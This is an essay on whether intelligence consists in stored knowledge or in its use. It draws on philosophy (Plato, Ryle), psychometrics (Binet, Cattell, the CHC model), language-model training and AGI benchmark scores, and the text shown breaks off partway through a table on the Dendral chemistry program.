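# Stored knowledge and its use as measures of human and artificial intelligence

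## What it means to hold information and to use it

People call someone intelligent who reasons well, learns quickly or copes with problems nobody prepared them for. How far intelligence depends on knowledge is an old dispute, which has gained practical importance now that computer systems are trained on a large part of the world's written text. On the storage account, intelligence is, or is at least best measured by, the amount of relevant information a person or system holds. On the use account, it depends on how well the person or system applies that information to its goals, especially in new situations.

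Wikipedia is a problem for the storage account. As Fyshe (2025) points out in *What is Intelligence?*, it holds a huge amount of information and has an efficient search mechanism, yet nobody would claim that it is intelligent. The use account also has a problem. A gifted reasoner who had never learned a number word, the name of a disease or what heat does to water could solve almost nothing when faced with a tax return or a feverish child, because she would have nothing to reason from. Fyshe, a computer scientist, counts memory as necessary for intelligence, along with learning, generalization (performing well on cases not in the training data) and the ability to take on new tasks. She doesn't claim that the four together are enough.

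The engineer Alistair MacFarlane makes a similar distinction in *Information, Knowledge & Intelligence* (2013). He defines knowledge as a store of information that has proved useful for acting, and intelligence as a capacity to acquire, adapt and use information when circumstances are unpredictable. Knowledge requires very little under this definition, since even a thermocouple "knows" the temperature at which its switch closes. Intelligence requires more, but the definition treats acquiring information and using it as one capacity, and a system might be good at one and poor at the other.

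### Four questions about intelligence

Stored knowledge could be part of intelligence, evidence of it, a cause of it or something it makes possible, and the case for each is different.

The number of facts people know can be evidence of how well they reason. If a hundred pupils sit through the same lessons, the better reasoners will probably follow and retain more, so a test of facts will sort the class roughly by reasoning ability. But if one pupil gets the answer sheet, her score goes up without any change in her reasoning. The score stops being evidence of reasoning ability once somebody can raise it directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* illustrates this relation with tree rings, which are evidence of a tree's age. Carving an extra ring would not make the tree any older.

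Stored knowledge can be the better measure of intelligence without being what intelligence consists of. In a population where people had similar chances to learn and nobody crammed for the test, a vocabulary quiz may predict good judgement better than a short puzzle does, even if good judgement doesn't consist of having a large vocabulary. Human intelligence tests measure both crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and practised skill) and fluid intelligence (reasoning through problems for which one has no learned solution).

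Knowledge and ability help produce each other. Knowing some algebra makes a person better at reasoning about physics. In the other direction, the philosophers Stanley and Williamson (2017) observe in *Skill* that a scientist knows one theory to be better than another through her skill at assessing theories, and that an outfielder knows where the ball will land through his skill at fielding. If that is right, a person's knowledge is partly a record of past intelligent activity, which is one more reason to treat it as evidence of intelligence. That inference is weaker when the knowledge was copied.

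Much of what intelligence makes possible can also be achieved without it. A handbook of drug doses has no intelligence, but it lets a tired nurse avoid a fatal mistake. People who care mainly about outcomes, good or bad, may therefore have reason to track what information a system holds, even if they think intelligence lies in using information.

### Possessing knowledge and having it in hand

The distinction between holding knowledge and using it goes back at least to Plato's *Theaetetus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921). Socrates and the young mathematician Theaetetus try to explain how people can make mistakes about things they know. Their first model is a block of wax in the soul, on which perceptions leave imprints. People make mistakes when they match a perception to the wrong imprint, as when someone sees Theodorus from far off and takes him for Theaetetus. The wax also explains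 why people differ in learning and memory. Those with soft wax learn quickly but forget, those with hard wax learn slowly but remember, and the wise have deep, smooth wax that takes a clear imprint and keeps it.

The wax model cannot explain errors in arithmetic. Some people add five and seven and get eleven. They mistake eleven for twelve, though they know both numbers. They aren't looking at anything, so the mistake can't come from fitting a perception to the wrong imprint.

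Socrates then distinguishes possessing from having. A man who has bought a cloak and left it at home possesses it but does not have it on. Similarly, a man who keeps wild birds in an aviary possesses them all, even when he has none in his hand. Socrates compares the soul to such an aviary, empty in childhood, where each bird is a piece of knowledge. Learning is catching a bird and shutting it in, and using what one has learned requires catching it again inside the aviary. An expert arithmetician can therefore possess the knowledge of every number and still have to count. He can also get a sum wrong by reaching for twelve and catching eleven, as a man might catch a ringdove when he wanted a pigeon.

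Socrates abandons the aviary model almost at once. The man who catches the wrong bird is still holding a piece of knowledge, so knowledge would be making him ignorant, which Socrates finds absurd. Theaetetus suggests that some of the birds might be pieces of ignorance. But a man who catches one of those will take it for knowledge, which brings back the original puzzle of how he can confuse two things he knows. One might add a further kind of knowledge for telling the birds apart. Socrates replies that this knowledge would need its own aviary, and the hunter would have to pick correctly from that one too, and so on in a circle.

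The aviary model fails to explain error, but its distinction between possessing knowledge and having it in hand still holds. That distinction is enough to describe an encyclopedia, which stores a vast amount of information but cannot retrieve any of it. The model's failure also reveals a problem with retrieval. If picking the right item requires consulting another item, somebody has to pick that one too, and so on.

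### The regress argument

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, built a general argument on this difficulty. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) starts from the way ordinary speech distinguishes stupidity from ignorance. A well-informed person can be silly, and someone who is good at judging arguments may be bad at remembering facts. Even when people assess someone's intellect, he says, they care less about how much the person knows than about the person's ability to discover truths and use them. They often deplore ignorance only because they think it results from stupidity, which amounts to treating a person's knowledge as evidence of intelligence.

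His target is what he calls the intellectualist legend, the idea that to act intelligently is to do two things, first considering some proposition about what to do and then carrying it out. On that picture a chef recites the recipe to himself before he cooks. Ryle's milder objection is that plenty of intelligent performance has no recipe behind it. A wit makes good jokes and cannot state the rules for making them, and people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down the rules of reasoning. His main objection is a regress:

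1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition, and considers it intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do more or less intelligently.
3. So the considering needs an earlier act of considering, which needs an earlier one still, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series before acting.
5. Yet people do act intelligently.

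Since steps 2, 4 and 5 look secure, we must reject step 1. Ryle finds that the regress arises in two places. The first is selection. A man about to rescue a swimmer must think of a relevant maxim and not a cooking recipe, and telling the relevant from the irrelevant already takes intelligence. The second is application. A maxim is general and the situation is particular, so a soldier can accept every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general.

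A related regress, which Ryle adapted from Lewis Carroll in 1946, concerns a student who understands an argument's premises and conclusion but cannot see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. The student accepts this too but still doesn't see it, and the same happens with each further truth the teacher supplies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ryle concluded that knowing a rule of inference is being able to perform an operation, not having an extra piece of information. This regress is harder for the storage account to explain than the other one, because the student learns something new each round and still cannot draw the inference.

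Stanley and Williamson replied in 2001, defending the view that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowing that something is the case. They took the regress to need two premises. The first is that whoever does anything uses knowledge of how to do it, and the second is that using knowledge of a proposition requires contemplating the proposition. They argued that the first is plausible only for intentional acts. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy man who trips uses no knowledge of how to trip. Contemplating a proposition need not be intentional either. A driver who brakes at a red light uses the knowledge that the light is red without setting out to contemplate it, so the contemplation requires no further know-how and the regress stops after one step. Carl Ginet had attacked the second premise in 1975. He argued that a person who turns the knob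 to leave a room uses the knowledge that turning it opens the door, without putting that proposition to themselves.

The reply seems to work against the argument in that form. It is less clear whether it works against Ryle's own argument, because his first premise was about what makes an act intelligent, while the version Stanley and Williamson answered is about what knowing how is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that the recent debate has misappropriated Ryle, if not misunderstood him. In *Against Intellectualism*, Noë (2005) declines to defend the regress argument as it stands but suspects that a similar one would succeed.

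In 2017 Brian Weatherson suggested that some performances are intelligent without being intentional, such as remembering to check the blind spot when reversing a car. Using the right fact at the right moment seems to be another. If every intelligent performance draws on know-how, and know-how is knowledge of propositions, then using that knowledge will again be intelligent or not, and the regress restarts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the propositional view can answer that checking the blind spot is merely evidence of know-how, as a tree's rings are evidence of its age, and that know-how need not guide it. This answer stops the regress, but if know-how does not guide the choice of the relevant fact, something else must explain why a good driver so reliably chooses well.

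Stanley and Williamson's positive view also faces a difficulty. On their account, I know how to swim if I know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way for me to swim. But an instructor can point at a swimmer and tell me truly that I could swim like that, and I still won't know how to swim. They answer that I must grasp the proposition under a "practical mode of presentation", that is, in a way suited to acting on it. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this does not solve the problem, and others find the notion obscure or suspect that it presupposes know-how. Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend it by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already perform. The debate continues in Rusu (2025), *Practical Modes of Presentation*, which illustrates the same gap with football, where knowing that one should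 kick the ball in a certain way is not always knowing how to score.

Ryle's argument still counts against any view that intelligence is a stock of statements plus the habit of looking them up, because the looking up has to be done well, and adding more statements will not ensure that. But he did not show that the missing part is something other than stored information. A program is also stored, and a computer runs it without first consulting a description of how to run programs. A defender of the storage view can therefore make the broader claim that intelligence consists of the procedures a system holds as well as the facts. How much of the original view this preserves depends on whether the amount a system holds is still a meaningful measure once procedures are included, since one short procedure can be more useful than a large collection of facts.

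### How a language model holds information

MacFarlane thought in 2013 that "artificial knowledge" would be a better name for artificial intelligence, because nobody could describe intelligence precisely enough to program it. MacFarlane expected human-level intelligence to remain beyond machines for decades, perhaps centuries. In making this forecast, MacFarlane assumed that someone would have to write the procedure down, which nobody does for language models.

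A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a long series of simple arithmetic operations, and the adjustable numbers in them are called parameters. Large models have many billions of parameters, which start out random. During training, the network receives passages of real text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually follows. The penalty is −log *p*, which with natural logarithms is about 0.7 when *p* is 1/2 and 4.6 when *p* is 1/100. An algorithm then calculates which direction to move each parameter to lower the penalty, and adjusts it slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. They usually then train the model on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement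 learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or program grades them, and the parameters are adjusted to make highly graded answers more probable.

A model stores everything it retains from training in its parameters, which do not separate facts from procedures. Some of this is memorized information about particular training examples, and some is the pattern behind them. Fyshe notes that many language models train on Wikipedia and learn to produce sensible sentences that differ from the ones in the training text. A model cannot hold more of Wikipedia's sentences word for word than Wikipedia does, so if it has some claim to intelligence that Wikipedia lacks, that claim must rest on something other than the amount of text it holds.

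The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that the model can take into account at one time. This text includes the user's question, any documents supplied with it and whatever the model has written so far. In ordinary use the parameters do not change, so anything new in a conversation is held only in the context window and is lost when the conversation ends unless surrounding software saves it. The parameters correspond roughly to Plato's aviary and the context window to the hand. The comparison is inexact because a model can answer that Lima is the capital of Peru without the fact having appeared in its context beforehand. The information in the parameters shapes the output directly, much as knowledge of the door guides Ginet's man when he turns the doorknob.

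A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Asked for 17 times 24, it might write that 17 times 20 is 340, that 17 times 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. Each step joins the context, so the next one can build on it. Writing more steps also means doing more computation on the problem. Researchers call the computation a trained model uses to answer a question test-time compute. Written steps can't guide everything the model does, although it may resemble the intellectualist legend, in which an agent recites propositions to itself before it acts. Ryle's regress explains why: some computation has to produce the first written step, and no written step came before it. If the model starts with a sensible approach rather than one of the many useless ones, that choice comes from its parameters.

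People compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and treat the scores as evidence about the models. Fyshe compares good testing to how a teacher checks whether a student understands a concept, by setting problems that require it but differ from those the student saw in class. This is hard to do with language models because their training text is so large that it may already contain the questions or close variants of them, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model can get the same score by recall that another model gets by working the problems out, so the score alone doesn't show which method a model used.

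## Knowledge and reasoning in human intelligence tests

A child who answers a test question correctly may have worked out the answer, or may have heard it from a parent the night before. Psychologists faced this problem with children long before it arose with machines. In Paris in the early 1900s, the psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon wanted a way to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes, and they didn't trust the parents to help. Parents who wanted to keep a child in the ordinary school would exaggerate what the child understood, while those who preferred an institution with free board and lodging might coach the child to fail.

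### Judgment before memory

*New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (Binet, 1905) describes three ways to assess a child. A doctor can look for bodily signs, a teacher can add up what the child has learned, and a psychologist can set tasks that make the child comprehend, judge, reason and invent. Binet wanted examiners to use all three. He thought the psychological method was the most direct, and he tried to leave schooling out of it. Examiners had to treat the child as unable to read or write and avoid any task that could be solved by rote learning.

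This reflected Binet's view that judgment, which he also called good sense and the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances, is the most important part of intelligence. Francis Galton, the first person to try to measure intelligence, had thought it depended on keen senses, as Henry Minton (1998) explains in an introduction to the 1905 paper. Binet replied that Helen Keller and Laura Bridgman were very intelligent despite being blind and deaf. He also considered memory much less important than judgment. He and Simon were studying a girl with a severe intellectual disability whose measured memory was far better than their own. Binet called memory and judgment independent, but her case shows that a good memory doesn't guarantee good judgment, not that the two are unrelated in most children.

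Binet's scale had thirty short tests, according to Brown (2016) in *Hebb and Cattell*. In the easiest, the examiner moves a lighted match and watches whether the child's eyes follow it. In a slightly harder one, the child has to tell chocolate from a similar piece of white wood by sight. Binet cared more about absurd mistakes than ordinary ones, and he designed even the memory tests to tempt children into absurd answers. An examiner could compare a child's results with those of other children and say how many years ahead or behind the child was. Binet said that this only ranked children and did not measure intelligence the way a ruler measures length.

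He also believed that he had completely excluded acquired information, which seems too strong, because a child who has never eaten chocolate has no particular reason to choose it over the wood.

### Fluid and crystallized ability

By the 1930s Binet's scale and its descendants were the most common intelligence tests, and the psychologist Raymond Cattell thought that they measured acquired skills and verbal ability more than intelligence. He and his colleagues wrote a test score as a sum of everything that affects it:

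*P* = *G* + *dG* + *c* + *t* + *f* + *fv* + *e* + *K*

Here *P* is the person's performance, *G* is the general ability that comes from genes, and *dG* is what the environment adds to that ability. The term *c* is how well the person's background fits the culture of the test, and *t* is familiarity with tests. The remaining terms are passing states such as tiredness (*f*), effort and interest (*fv*), special abilities (*K*) and chance errors (*e*). A tester wants to know *G* + *dG* but sees only *P*. Cattell therefore tried to reduce *c* with a "culture-free" test that needed no words, even for its instructions. He had only partial success. When his group gave four tests to American-born and immigrant children, an existing performance test was more culture-free than his.

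Donald Hebb, who studied neurosurgical patients in Montreal in the late 1930s, found a different fault. One man's IQ on the American version of Binet's scale rose from 83 to 94 after surgeons removed his frontal lobes to treat epilepsy. Another patient, after an operation on the right temporal lobe, scored about 1.5 standard deviations above average on language tests but below average on non-verbal ones, and failed one of those completely. To explain these results, Hebb proposed that people may need intellectual power to produce a superior response for the first time but not to go on producing it. An adult with a brain injury could then keep using skills that he could not have learned after the injury.

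In 1943 Cattell published the terms "fluid" and "crystallized" ability, which psychologists still use. He defined fluid ability as a general ability to perceive relations between things, new or old. He defined crystallized ability as habits of discrimination that people first build up in a field by using fluid ability, and that no longer require insight. Brown argues from letters between Cattell and Hebb that Cattell adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them. Cattell did acknowledge in print that Hebb had independently stated two thirds of the theory.

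In a typical crystallized item, the test-taker has to say what "reluctant" means. In a typical fluid item, the test-taker sees a row of figures in which an arrow makes a quarter-turn and gains a dot at each step, and has to work out the next figure. Nobody learns that answer at school, although practice with such puzzles can help. Crystallized ability, as Cattell defined it, covers more than vocabulary. It includes a bookkeeper's skill at spotting suspicious entries as well as the facts she can recite, so it is close to the version of the storage account that counts procedures along with facts.

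Cattell's account of how fluid and crystallized ability are connected is known as investment theory. It holds that people use fluid ability to learn, and what they learn becomes crystallized ability. How much a person knows also depends on schooling, interests and hours of study. The theory predicts that the two abilities rise together in childhood and that knowledge lasts after reasoning declines. It also predicts that, of two children who know the same amount today, the better reasoner will know more in a few years. This last prediction is harder to test because researchers have to follow the same children over time. A correlation at a single date is not enough, since it would also appear if good schools improved both abilities.

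The evidence on age fits the theory reasonably well. Cattell thought that fluid ability rises until adolescence and then slowly declines. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine analysed data from 48,537 online participants and the norms of standard IQ and memory tests. Some abilities peaked around the end of secondary school, some held steady until people's thirties, and others, including vocabulary, peaked in their forties or later. Studies like this compare people of different ages at one time, so changes in schooling between generations may explain part of the pattern.

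Verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, which roughly represent crystallized and fluid ability, correlate at about 0.6 in the norms for the fourth edition of Wechsler's adult intelligence scale. Differences in one therefore account statistically for about a third of the differences in the other (0.6² = 0.36). This makes a vocabulary score useful evidence of reasoning ability across a large group, but it can mislead badly about one person.

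### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model

In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which he explained by a general factor, *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single weighted combination of test scores typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the differences between people across a set of tests. Later psychologists used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying variables that could produce the observed correlations. John Horn extended Cattell's theory, and John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor-analysis studies arranged their results in three layers. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model combines their work.

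The top layer of the model is *g*, the middle layer contains broad abilities, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as induction. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version, which has 16 broad abilities. One is fluid reasoning, and at least four cover acquired knowledge: comprehension-knowledge, domain-specific knowledge, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Others include short-term memory, long-term storage and retrieval, vision, hearing, several kinds of speed, smell, and touch. Most major IQ tests now follow the model at least implicitly.

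Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary, which is well established, from *g* as a cause of performance, which is disputed. The correlations between test scores don't show that *g* is a mechanism in the mind that does the reasoning, because they could also arise if tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, or if abilities help one another develop. One recent theory treats intelligence as a growing network of connected facts and procedures. If something like that is right, there may be no pure reasoning ability separate from what people have learned, and a test that removed all knowledge would measure very little.

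### What adults know and how well they work

Phillip Ackerman thought that intelligence tests underestimate adults' intelligence. In *A Theory of Adult Intellectual Development* (1996), he distinguished intelligence as process (reasoning, speed and similar capacities) from intelligence as knowledge. Personality and interests help determine what people learn, and adults specialize. A standard test covers things that nearly everyone has had a chance to learn, so it misses most of what a midwife or a tax lawyer knows. In a study published in 2000, Ackerman tested 228 college-educated adults, aged 21 to 62, in 18 fields of knowledge. Middle-aged participants generally knew more than younger ones, although older participants had lower fluid ability.

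The study does not settle whether the midwife's knowledge is part of her intelligence or a product of it. Ackerman counts it as part of intelligence, while Binet would have left it to the teacher's examination rather than an intelligence test. On either view, knowledge matters a great deal to whether someone can do the job.

In *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance, and Supervisory Ratings of Job Performance*, Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986) combined four studies of soldiers, with 1,474 people in all, that measured general mental ability, experience, job knowledge and performance on work samples. They separated the effect of ability that runs through job knowledge from the rest of its effect. Job knowledge was the strongest determinant of performance on the work samples, and ability contributed mainly by helping people acquire that knowledge.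 The effect of ability on knowledge was larger when they held experience constant.

This is close to what investment theory predicts, though the method assumes the direction of causation and cannot prove it. The jobs were also only of intermediate complexity. In a job with established procedures, most problems have a teachable solution, so it is not surprising that knowing the solutions accounts for much of the effect. Reasoning might contribute more directly in work where problems rarely repeat.

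### From a person's skill to a machine's

People routinely infer intelligence from skill. If a colleague learns Hungarian in a year, others conclude that she is clever, and they are often right. The inference works because people start with little knowledge and learn under similar limits, such as having only 24 hours in a day.

Suppose the number of facts a learner knows equals the number she has met multiplied by the share she retains and can use. If two pupils each meet 1,000 facts, and one retains 300 and the other 600, their scores reflect how well they learn. A third pupil meets 100,000 facts and retains only 2 per cent, so she knows 2,000. She scores highest, although she is by far the least efficient learner.

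Language models resemble the third learner, at least in exposure. A person who read 250 words a minute for four hours a day would read about 440 million words in twenty years. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, and one trillion is more than two thousand times that person's reading. The comparison leaves out everything people learn by seeing and doing, but it shows that the similar limits no longer hold.

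In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task depends on built-in knowledge and experience as well as intelligence. Developers can supply as much of the first two as their resources allow, either by writing the solution into a program, as chess programmers partly did, or by training on millions of examples. High skill is then weak evidence of how the system would cope with a task that nobody had prepared it for. In Cattell's equation, developers can raise *c* and *t* almost without limit. Chollet concluded that a measure of intelligence should account for the knowledge and experience used to produce a skill, and proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

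Chollet's argument weakens the inference from skill to intelligence, but it doesn't show that a highly skilled machine lacks intelligence. A defender of the storage account could also reject its starting point, since a slow student who finally masters organic chemistry knows as much of it as a quick one, and on that account how long she took is irrelevant. The argument is therefore strongest against people who treat knowledge as evidence of something else, which is how intelligence tests have mostly used it.

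A language model's failures are also harder to interpret than a person's. An adult who cannot say which letter is missing from "do_r" probably has serious difficulty reading. GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, had trouble with the letters inside words partly because its input consists of tokens, which often contain several letters.

### A human test plan for machines

Despite these difficulties, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, based a test plan for machines on the CHC model in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The plan has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and leaves out bodily skills. They scored GPT-4 and its 2025 successor GPT-5 as follows.

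| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say which continent desertification threatens most | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find *k* so that the integral of *kxe*^(−2*x*) from 0 to infinity is 1 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out who in a group meets two conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
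| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Pick the flat pattern that will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

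The reasoning task shows that such an item needs little special knowledge. David and Mr. Zhang both know Jack, and everyone in the group who knows Jack has a master's degree. Jack and David both know Ms. Lin, and everyone who knows her is from Shanghai. Only David knows both Jack and Ms. Lin, so he must have a master's degree and be from Shanghai. A solver has to know what "everyone" means, but knowing facts about Shanghai does not help.

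Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, reasoning contributed seven, more than any other ability, and general knowledge contributed one. Judged by how they use knowledge, the models had changed a great deal in two years. The test cannot show whether their stored knowledge had grown much, because its general knowledge questions cover only what well-educated people tend to know. A model that already scores 8 out of 10 on them has little room to improve, however many specialist facts it adds. The test also gives credit for acquired knowledge and skill under reading and writing and under mathematics. Together with general knowledge, these supplied 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57.

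In the table, "long-term memory storage" means taking in and keeping new information from recent experience, such as remembering a shopping list heard the day before. The facts a model already holds count as general knowledge, and how easily and accurately it recalls them counts as retrieval. GPT-5 could therefore hold most of what an educated adult knows and still score zero for storage, as it did, because that score measures its ability to learn during use. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this deficit to amnesia and describe how developers work around it, for instance by putting a whole project into the context window each time.

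These scores are also rather coarse. They are in whole points, and human graders decide whether a system can do each task, so different graders may reach different totals. GPT-4's zero for reasoning does not necessarily mean it never reasoned correctly.

### Objections to the score

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to giving ten abilities equal weight. In people, fluid reasoning is more closely tied to *g* than processing speed is, and a slow system can still learn, whereas one that retains nothing cannot build on experience, however fast it is. His illustrative weights, based on human data, include 14 per cent for reasoning, 13 for knowledge, 7 for long-term storage and 6 for speed. Applied to the published scores, they raise GPT-4's total to about 30 and GPT-5's to about 64. His main complaint was that equal weighting penalises a complete failure to store memories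 too lightly, but his own weights penalise it even less, because such memory is only moderately related to *g* in people. Human data may be a poor guide here, since psychologists rarely see healthy adults who reason well but cannot form memories.

His other proposal deals with the problem more directly. Evaluators would teach a system something, wait, and test it again without giving it the earlier conversation or any outside notes. A system that scored well on the first day and badly on the next would lose credit.

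Averaging is a separate problem, because strength in one ability can hide the absence of another whatever the weights. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of *p* punish weak scores more. For two abilities at 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) is 50, and *p* = −1 gives 40. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. (He takes 58 as GPT-5's ordinary average, a point above the current figure.)

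A single zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other scores, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of number greatly affects the result. His geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 comes from replacing zero with one millionth of a full score, while using one hundredth would give about 39. He points out that his stricter scores are closer to the same models' results on some hard reasoning tests, but percentages on two different tests can agree by accident. His objection to averaging still seems right. Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept it and recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total.

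Weights and formulas won't help if the tests measure something different in a machine than in a person. When a person repeats a list of numbers in reverse, the test measures how much she can hold in mind. A language model still has the list in its context window, so the same task requires it to remember very little. Both models got full marks for working memory in text, but it is unclear what human ability those marks correspond to.

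The correlations that led psychologists to *g* are hard to interpret in models as well. Krakauer finds that one combination of scores accounts for 90 per cent of the differences among 19 language models on five benchmarks, far more than in people. But human test-takers are sampled from a natural population, whereas models are successive products that companies try to improve. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, they learn from overlapping text, and developers try to do well on known benchmarks. Any of these would raise the correlations even without a common reasoning ability. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) also found a strong general factor in a sample of 591 models, but preferred to call it achievement. They thought it resembled crystallized intelligence and saw little evidence of fluid intelligence.

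That conclusion may not carry over to reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the share that one combination captures fell from 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64 per cent among those released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that depth of search was separating from breadth of recall, which is roughly the division Cattell drew in people. But he accepts that the later group, with only four models, is too small to confirm a second factor.

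In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a rival plan. They argue that earlier efforts lack solid comparisons with people. They would give the same private tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's score in each of ten faculties would be the percentage of people it outperforms. The plan puts knowledge under memory but makes learning a separate faculty. This answers the objection about human baselines but not the one about what scores mean, because a machine can outperform most people on a task using a different method. Burnell and colleagues have so far published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

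No 2026 model appears to have a published score on the earlier plan by Hendrycks and colleagues. Its website still listed only the two original totals in August 2026. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared the plan's psychometric definition of AGI with other definitions, using evidence on AI systems from 2024 and 2025. Those systems did not qualify as AGI under the psychometric definition, but could under one based on task performance. Newer models will probably score higher than GPT-5, but it is hard to say by how much.

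Memory storage is the most uncertain part. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, an opinion piece by the consultancy Forrester, says that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can learn within a session but can't keep what it learned. If so, the model alone might still score near zero. But a developer can add a harness, the software around a model that manages its memory and tools, that saves notes and reloads them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would regard this workaround as hiding the weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, though they admit that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator.

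## Intelligence as a large stock of knowledge

In test plans based on human abilities, knowledge counts for only part of the total score. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, attributed intelligent behaviour mostly to knowledge. Both were computer scientists with long experience of building AI programs. Edward Feigenbaum had worked on a successful chemistry program since the 1960s, and Douglas Lenat was three years into a project to write down common sense for computers. Their ten-page conference paper became a 66-page article in *Artificial Intelligence*, volume 47 (1991). The article is probably the strongest case anyone has made for the storage account.

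### The Knowledge Principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum define intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution quickly among what looks to observers like an immense number of possibilities. Someone who already knows roughly where the solution lies doesn't have to search much, and seems brilliant mainly to people who lack that knowledge.

Their Knowledge Principle is that a system understands and acts at a high level of competence primarily because of the specific knowledge it "can bring to bear" on its field. They count concepts, methods and heuristics (rules of thumb) as knowledge, along with facts, so this is the broad version of the storage account, which includes procedures. The word "specific" rules out the idea that a few general methods of reasoning would be enough. In their view, most of what is useful in one field loses its power when generalized to others. Knowledge also saves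 people from repeating difficult searches. For example, most of us know about electricity without having flown a kite in a thunderstorm.

The principle is a claim about what causes competence, and the definition of intelligence that goes with it is about finding solutions, which is something a system does. The phrase "can bring to bear" also makes the use of knowledge part of the principle. If a program stores the right rule but never retrieves it, the rule adds nothing to its competence. Counting the knowledge that matters therefore requires finding out which items the system can use, since a count of everything it stores could be far too high.

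How much knowledge is enough depends on the task. Lenat and Feigenbaum mark three thresholds on a curve of performance against amount known:

- At the well-formedness threshold, a system has the minimum it needs to state the problem at all.
- At the competence threshold, it performs like a typical practitioner. On the way there, each added piece of knowledge brings a growing benefit.
- At the total expert threshold, it can handle almost all the rare cases too. Knowledge added after this point is worth even less per piece.

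A person who has never heard of a car battery cannot ask whether it is flat. Once she knows the common faults, she can repair most cars, and after that she mostly learns about faults she may see once in ten years. By one estimate, a program could become competent at many useful tasks with only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules, and the same number again would take it much of the way to total expertise.

This curve makes it hard to measure intelligence by the amount of knowledge. If 500 rules make a program competent, the next 500 double its stock but help only with unusual cases. The paper also accepts that, beyond competence, knowledge and search are fairly evenly balanced. A mechanic who works out a rare fault may do about as well as one who remembers it. The paper also allows that fast enough hardware could reach some fixed goals, such as beating every human at chess, without much knowledge.

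### Dendral

Their main example is Dendral, the chemistry program that Feigenbaum built at Stanford with Joshua Lederberg, Bruce Buchanan and Carl Djerassi. Dendral used a molecule's chemical formula and laboratory measurements to work out its structure, meaning which atoms are bonded to which. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the program had fewer structures left to consider as it used more knowledge of chemistry.

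| Knowledge used | Structures left | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Topology (limits of three-dimensional space) | 42,867,912 | |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 | 2.9-fold |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 | 11.5-fold |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 | 1.2-fold |
| Rules for interpreting NMR data | 1 | 1,074,648-fold |

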